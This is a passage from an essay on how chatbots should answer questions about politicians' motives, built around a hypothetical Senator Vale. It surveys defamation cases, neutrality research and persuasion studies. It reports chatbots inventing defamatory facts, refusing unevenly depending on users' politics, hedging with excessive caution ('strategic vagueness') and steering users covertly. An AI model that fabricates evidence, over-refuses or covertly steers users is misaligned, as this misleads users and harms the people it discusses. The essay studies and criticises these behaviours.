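German courts have moved faster, partly because a plaintiff there can get an order to stop a false statement without proving that the speaker was at fault. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok wrote in a public post on X that Campact, a political campaign group, received government money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must stop Grok from repeating the claim.

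In May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams, and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each repetition. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the court's reasons: the Overviews used their own words, they contained claims found in none of the sources, and treating them like ordinary search results would have left the victims without a remedy. Google could not rely on the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to services that host other people's content. The ruling is not final, and Google has said it will appeal.

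According to its published summary, the judgment in LG München I (2026) extends liability beyond false statements of fact to unlawful expressions of opinion. ASIS International reports that the court also held that freedom of speech does not protect statements by an AI. If higher courts agree, a chatbot's harsh opinion about a politician's motives could have less protection in Germany than the same opinion from a journalist.

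European data-protection law offers another route, because the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers that mentioned the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man who had asked ChatGPT about himself. ChatGPT had falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, and had mixed this with true details about his family and home town.

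Neither man needed to show that his reputation had suffered or that anyone else had read the answer. A claim about why Vale voted no would also be personal data if Vale lived in Europe. But a regulator would find it as hard as a court would to show that the stated motive was false, and blocking every answer that mentioned Vale would hide Vale's voting record from voters.

### Inventing the evidence for a motive

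Nearly all these disputes are about facts a chatbot invented, such as a conviction, a lawsuit or a source of income. A court can check such claims against records, so the AI companies in these cases have mostly argued about fault and publication instead of truth. None of the cases depends on a chatbot's opinion about why a politician acted.

The two overlap because an explanation of a motive needs evidence. Asked for the "real" reason for Vale's vote, a chatbot might answer:

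> Vale voted no for the money. Shortly before the vote, Vale assured drug executives at a private dinner that the bill would fail, and the Senate ethics committee is now investigating.

Suppose the dinner never happened and there is no investigation. The first sentence alone might count as an inference from known donations, like Lemann's about Haynes. The second sentence makes two false claims that a court could check, and the opinion loses much of its protection because it rests on them. In England, the defence of honest opinion would fail if the opinion depended on facts that never existed.

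Chatbots have already invented supporting evidence of this kind. Grok made up a claim that Campact received government funding, and Google's AI Overview made up a government lawsuit against Wolf River. The Indian news agency ANI is suing OpenAI in Delhi, partly because ChatGPT allegedly cited an ANI interview with a political figure that never took place. An invented quotation could be especially damaging in an answer about motive, because a politician's own words are among the best evidence of their motives.

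A chatbot can also exaggerate the contents of a real document. The US securities regulator accused the businessman Sergii Grybniak of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities, and he settled the remaining claims without admitting anything. He is suing Google and X because their AI tools wrote that a court had held him responsible for deception or fraud. Similarly, a chatbot could read that a campaign group had filed an ethics complaint against Vale and report that Vale had broken the ethics rules.

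Vale would still have to prove actual malice in an American court, and a company that had never received a complaint about the dinner would probably win. The company's position would be weaker if Vale complained and the chatbot then repeated the story to another user.

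## How should a model answer?

A chatbot can answer a question about Senator Vale's motive without legal risk and still tell the user nothing new. Within the law, a developer can choose from at least four policies. The model can decline to speculate, report what supporters and critics say, present the evidence and let the user judge, or give a calibrated judgement. Developers generally want political answers to be neutral, but one could defend any of these policies as neutral, so it helps to define neutrality first.

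### Can an answer be neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no answer is completely neutral, because a moderate view is still a political position and staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from slanted text and human ratings. The paper concludes that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. For a single answer, its approximations include refusing, presenting every reasonable view, and labelling a slanted answer as slanted.

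The argument is most convincing for disputes about values, such as whether cheaper medicines now are worth fewer new ones later. A question about Vale's motive is different because it has a true answer, even if nobody can find it, and that answer need not lie midway between the parties. Fisher and colleagues also grant that one kind of neutrality may be possible, in which the justification for a position doesn't depend on any particular view of the good life. A model can meet something like that standard here, because the dates of Vale's votes and donations are a reason to doubt that the money was decisive, whether or not the reader supports price controls.

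Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people react. They start with the answers that nobody could change to please one side more without pleasing the other side less. Among these, the neutral answer is the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval:

gap = |approval from side 1 − approval from side 2|

In one study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one paragraph for each side got average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. Approval was only slightly higher, at 0.74 and 0.75, for answers that took the reader's side. Approval was lower when the user's question was politically charged.

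Stray and his co-authors chose disputes about values. Approval is a less suitable test for a claim about motive, because Vale's supporters may prefer a vague answer about a damaging memo to an accurate one. The researchers expect that having to satisfy opponents will encourage factual answers, but they have not tested this on factual disputes.

### Declining to speculate

The case for declining is that a model can't verify a motive, and a wrong guess can harm a real person. Always declining also treats all politicians alike. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well on safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly on usefulness and user control.

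Talking about motives may also do harm. *The Consequences of Strategic News Coverage for Democracy*, a meta-analysis of 32 studies, examined news that treats politics as a game of tactics. It found that such coverage increased political cynicism and reduced knowledge of the issues, each by about a third of a standard deviation, but found no evidence that it reduced participation. A user who hears only about Vale's donors may never learn what the bill would have done. But a chatbot could avoid that by adding a sentence about the bill, so the finding is only a weak reason not to discuss motives.

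Models don't always decline evenly across users, either. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that refusals on contested topics varied with the user's politics. One system took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and refused 97% of the time with everyone else. All the systems except GPT looked balanced if the researchers made the generous assumption that a refusal is a moderate answer.

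Habitual hedging can also influence people. In *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026), a list of ten covert ways in which models may steer users includes "strategic vagueness", such as replying that many factors could be involved, and the refusal of legitimate questions out of excessive caution. The researchers tried five prompts for each of the ten on three models, and every model produced at least one example. This shows that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. They call these patterns "hidden intentions", though they accept that some may be accidents of training. (Inferring an intention from an evasive answer is about as hard as inferring Vale's motive from a vote.)

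A vague answer, such as "Many factors influence a senator's vote," leaves users as suspicious or trusting as they were before, whether or not anyone intended that effect. In Vale's case, it would probably be unfair to the senator because it omits the years of earlier opposition.

### Reporting what each side says

A model that attributes every claim avoids taking a side and tells users what the public argument is about. Encyclopedias work in a similar way. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) tests articles against a definition of neutrality inspired by Wikipedia's rule, under which an article presents significant viewpoints fairly and in proportion and doesn't state seriously contested claims as fact. A model can easily neglect proportion when it quotes one critic and one supporter.

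Journalists have long argued about this style, which they call "he said, she said". Ohio State University's *Passive news reports may lead readers to feel they can't find the truth* describes an experiment by a researcher named Pingree, in which a single such story could weaken readers' confidence in their ability to find the truth in politics. *Effects of journalistic adjudication on factual beliefs, news evaluations, information seeking* (2014) found that readers could form more accurate beliefs, and think better of the news, when the journalist settled the factual dispute. But settling it lowered that confidence among readers who cared less about the issue.

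A journalist could not establish Vale's motive in this way, but could establish when the first donation arrived. A chatbot could too, so it should state the dates as facts and attribute only the interpretations to the people who made them.

This policy also depends on who has spoken publicly. If a campaign publishes an accusation in the morning, a chatbot can report it as "what critics say" by the afternoon. An obscure senator may have active opponents and no one to answer their accusations.

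### Leaving the verdict to the user

Under the third policy, the model supplies the facts and the user draws the conclusion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Users can at least inspect a list of sourced facts about Vale. Such a list also suits users who disagree about how often money decides votes.

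But the model has to choose which facts to include and in what order. Ten sentences about ten donations would look worse for Vale than one sentence giving the total, although the evidence is much the same. Research suggests that the number of claims matters for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) found that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people changed their minds (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be perfect prediction). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well (0.75). Readers were also bad at noticing which persuaders made more false claims.

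A bare list of facts also leaves the hardest part, interpreting them, to the user, who is less prepared to do it than the model. Many users won't realize that the order of events matters more than the size of the donations unless somebody tells them.

### Giving a calibrated judgement

A model can answer the question by giving a calibrated judgement of which explanation the evidence favours and by how much. It should revise that judgement when the evidence changes.

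The main difficulty with a model's estimates of a politician's motives is that nobody can easily check them. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days soon finds out whether it rained on about seventy of them, but the truth about a senator's motive may never come out. Developers could test models on historical cases by giving them only what the public knew at the time and comparing their estimates with records released later. The records would have to be newer than the model's training data, or the model might repeat an answer it was trained on.

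A judgement also depends on the prior, so a model that gives a single probability chooses that prior for every reader. It can largely avoid this by reporting how much the evidence should change a reader's estimate. For example, it can say "Vale's record makes it less likely that the money was decisive", which is useful to any reader, instead of "there is a 10% chance", which is useful only to readers who share its prior.

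### One verdict for millions of people

Newspaper columnists often misjudge politicians, but their mistakes vary, whereas a chatbot may give nearly the same answer to everyone who asks. Suppose the invented memo has turned up, making the probability that the donations were decisive 82%. If a model tells a million people flatly that money decided Vale's vote, there is an 18% chance that it has misinformed all of them. If it tells them that the memo makes this likely but doesn't prove it, the answer is sound whether or not money decided the vote. The size of the audience is therefore a stronger reason to avoid flat verdicts than to avoid calibrated ones. It is also a reason not to refuse, since a million people would then fail to learn about the memo.

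Asking a second chatbot may not help much. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six models from different companies. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views, and the models' effects were very similar. Some of this influence may be healthy, because opinions tended to move in the same direction as in earlier experiments where citizens studied balanced materials and debated one another.

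A model may also influence people's opinions when it leaves the verdict to them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues studied 616 people in Britain, most of whom talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism. Opinions became more favourable to feminism even when the researchers gave the model no position to defend. The study covered only one topic and one older model.

In the laboratory, that influence can be considerable. In a *Nature* study summarised in AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, likely Trump voters who talked to a pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of traditional political advertisements. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters did. When the researchers contacted participants again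 five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinion.

The people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a model that was trying to persuade them. Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Their attitudes moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

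Two recent reviews are similarly sceptical about AI's influence outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability is between an ordinary person's and a typical professional's.

None of these experiments measured beliefs about a politician's motives. Kalla's small figure may understate the effect of an answer about Vale, because the user has asked to hear about the subject. Most people also know little about any one senator, so they may have no firm opinion. If half a million of Vale's constituents asked, an effect of even one percentage point would change the views of 5,000 people. Some chatbots already go beyond explaining votes and recommend candidates, as McQue (2026) reported just before the midterm elections in *AI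 chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

### Four answers about Senator Vale

The user's question is "What's the real reason Vale voted no?" A model that declines to speculate might reply:

> I don't speculate about politicians' private motives. In public, Vale said that price controls would delay new medicines.

A model that reports both sides might reply:

> Critics say Vale voted no to please drug makers, who have given the senator $400,000. Supporters say Vale was protecting 12,000 jobs and has always opposed price controls.

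A model that lays out the evidence might reply:

> Vale said that price controls would delay new medicines. Drug makers have given Vale $400,000, and the state has 12,000 pharmaceutical jobs. Vale opposed price controls for years before the first donation. The public record doesn't show which of these things, if any, decided the vote.

A model that gives a calibrated judgement might reply:

> The record doesn't settle whether the donations decided Vale's vote, but it gives little reason to think they did, because Vale opposed price controls for years before receiving any. The $400,000 may still have influenced the vote, and so may the state's 12,000 pharmaceutical jobs. Vale's stated reason is that price controls would delay new medicines. A private message linking the vote to a donation would change this assessment.

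| Policy | Accuracy | Usefulness | Fairness | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | True, but omits most of the record | Low | Repeats only Vale's side | Very low |
| Report both sides | True if both sides said it | Moderate | Depends on who has spoken | Low, unless the critics allege a crime |
| Lay out evidence | True, but gives no sense of weight | Good for a patient reader | Good if the selection is fair | Low |
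| Calibrated judgement | True if the weighing is sound | High | Good if the standard is the same for everyone | Low if the facts are right |

The first answer gives only the senator's own explanation, though it looks the most cautious. The second presents Vale's long opposition as a claim by supporters and omits that it began before the donations, which makes a documented fact sound like a talking point. The second could also be the riskiest legally if the critics it quotes had said "bribe".

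Suppose the memo appears in the newspapers. The first answer would stay the same. The second might add a line from the critics and a denial from the supporters. The third would include the memo, and the fourth would reach a different conclusion. If an answer would be the same whatever the evidence, the user learns nothing about the evidence from it, which is a serious defect in a reply to a factual question.

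The fourth answer is the best if the model has weighed the facts correctly. The third is a sensible fallback when the evidence is too limited or too complicated to weigh. The two answers differ by only a sentence or two, so a model can switch between them without changing its whole approach.

### A procedure

A model could produce answers like these by working through six steps:

1. Restate a loaded premise in neutral words, and say so if the evidence doesn't support it.
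2. Give the politician's stated reason.
3. List the documented facts with their sources, including facts that count against the user's suspicion.
4. Name the rival explanations, and allow for several being true at once.
5. Say how strongly the facts favour each explanation.
6. Say what evidence would change the assessment.

The facts come before the explanations so that the model doesn't pick an explanation first and then look for evidence to fit it. The editors of *Fact* did this when they chose their diagnosis of Barry Goldwater and then collected opinions to support it. A model that starts by assuming the motive is money can just as easily go looking for donations. The last step makes the answer easier to correct because the user learns what to look for.

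For "Why is Vale selling out to the drug companies?", the result might be:

> Vale voted against the drug-price bill, saying that price controls would delay new medicines. I found no sign that Vale had changed position. Senate records show that Vale opposed such controls for years before campaign filings list the first of $400,000 in donations from drug makers. Conviction, the state's 12,000 pharmaceutical jobs and the donations could all have influenced the vote. The dates suggest that the donations weren't the deciding reason, but they don't show whether Vale acted from conviction or concern about jobs. Support for price controls before the donations, or a message tying the vote to a donation, would suggest that the money mattered more.

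A real answer would link to the two records. Most users won't want all six steps every time, and someone who asks casually could get the second sentence, the dates and a brief caveat. The model should still go through the other steps before deciding what to leave out.

### Swapping the senator's party

To test whether a model applies the procedure fairly, a tester can give it Vale's case twice, once with Vale as a Democrat and once as a Republican. The test is fair only if the evidence is the same both times. Fisher and colleagues call this kind of consistency "uniform neutrality", and one of their examples is that a model should express similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama. That example goes too far for questions about conduct, because two presidents with different records may deserve different answers.

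A model that applies the same standard to both parties may still need to answer differently when only the senator's party changes, because party is itself evidence. Suppose that 90% of Republicans but only 30% of Democrats would vote against a price-control bill if donations weren't decisive. Suppose also that a senator of either party whose vote depended on donations would vote no 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a no vote is then 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06, for a Republican and 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, for a Democrat. From a starting probability of 20%, a no vote raises the probability that donations were decisive to 21% for the Republican and 44% for the Democrat, so a model would be right to be more suspicious of the Democrat.

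The tester should therefore add that both parties split evenly on the bill, and give the two senators the same state, donors and voting history. Suppose that the model then answers each version 200 times, and calls the donations the likely reason in 30% of its answers about one party and 18% of its answers about the other. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042

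The 12-percentage-point gap is nearly three times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The tester should repeat the test with the loaded question, and again with users who mention their own politics, since the audit of refusals found that models respond to that too.

A model that gives consistently poor answers would still pass the first test, so a second test keeps the party the same and changes the evidence. If the tester adds the memo, the model should become more suspicious of Vale. If the tester deletes the years of earlier opposition, the model should become somewhat less confident that the money didn't matter.

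### Hard cases

Sometimes records do prove a motive. In 1973 President Richard Nixon said he had limited the investigation of the Watergate break-in for reasons of national security. A tape released the following year recorded him approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's inquiry, and he admitted he had been aware of the plan's political advantages. A chatbot should say plainly that Nixon was trying to protect himself politically and cite the tape. It should not answer that historians disagree about his motives, even if they disagree about much else.

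When a leader's stated reason is false, the model should give the reason and the correction in the same sentence, so that nobody reads one without the other. It shouldn't then suggest the worst possible motive in its place. The Supreme Court showed the same restraint in the census case. If the leader has a long history of false statements, their word is weak evidence, but that doesn't make the opposite of what they say true.

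When a user asks whether Senator Vale is a narcissist, the model should follow the Goldwater Rule and decline to diagnose, but it can describe what Vale has done. A user worried about Vale's fitness for office will learn more from missed votes, broken promises or the accounts of former staff than from a label. If Vale has publicly disclosed a diagnosis, the model can report it as Vale's own statement.

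"Unclear" is an honest reply to "Money or principle? One word", but it is a little misleading because it suggests that the evidence is evenly divided, when it leans against the money as the deciding reason. Adding a sentence would fix this, and most people who demand one word will tolerate the addition. If Vale had written in an email that the donations decided the vote, "Money" would be a fair reply.

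The model can also write a one-sided essay if a user wants one, but persuasive writing is prone to exaggeration. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The model should therefore check each claim in the essay as carefully as it would in a neutral answer. Labeling the essay as one-sided also helps. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 policy positions tested. The label belongs in the title, for example "The Case Against Senator Vale", because people copy text without the surrounding chat.

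Satire can be less fair than an essay as long as nobody could mistake it for a report. A sketch in which Vale installs a coin slot on the Senate desk is safe because no reader will believe it happened. A realistic memo in which Vale thanks a named company for its payment is a forgery even if it's meant as a joke, and people who see only a screenshot of it may think it's real.

Finally, some questions about political motives concern private people. Suppose a nurse asks Vale a hostile question at a town hall, the clip spreads, and a user asks a chatbot who paid her. There is probably no public record to infer anything from, and she has no press office to respond for her. If she sued for defamation in the United States, she would also usually have less to prove than Vale would. The model could say that it found no evidence of payment and that asking a senator a question needs no special explanation.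 It should not search her old posts, employer and relatives for a motive. Vale's chief of staff is not a private person in this sense, at least for decisions made in that job.

### When balance misleads

A balanced answer is appropriate when the question is whether Vale's vote was right, because people disagree about how to weigh present savings against future medicines. Balance can mislead when the question is why Vale voted that way. If emails show that the donations were decisive and a spokesperson denies it, the answer should include the denial, but giving each side one sentence would suggest that the emails and the denial are equally good evidence.

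Lists can create the same impression, because a reader who sees conviction, jobs and money in a row may suppose that each is about as likely as the others. Adding a fourth explanation, such as an online theory that a foreign government is blackmailing Vale, would make the answer less accurate, even if it looked more open-minded. Chatbots can spread theories like that. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss conspiracy theories with models, and found that the models could strengthen belief in a theory as well as weaken it. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting them. When a user asks why Vale voted no, the model should leave out the blackmail theory unless the user asks about it, in which case the model should say that it found no evidence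 for it.

Complaints don't reliably show where an answer is unbalanced. Stray and colleagues received some about false balance, including one from a participant who insisted that there were not two sides to school vouchers. There are two sides, because vouchers involve a choice between values. Vale's critics and supporters could complain just as sincerely about an answer that gave the correct dates of the donations.
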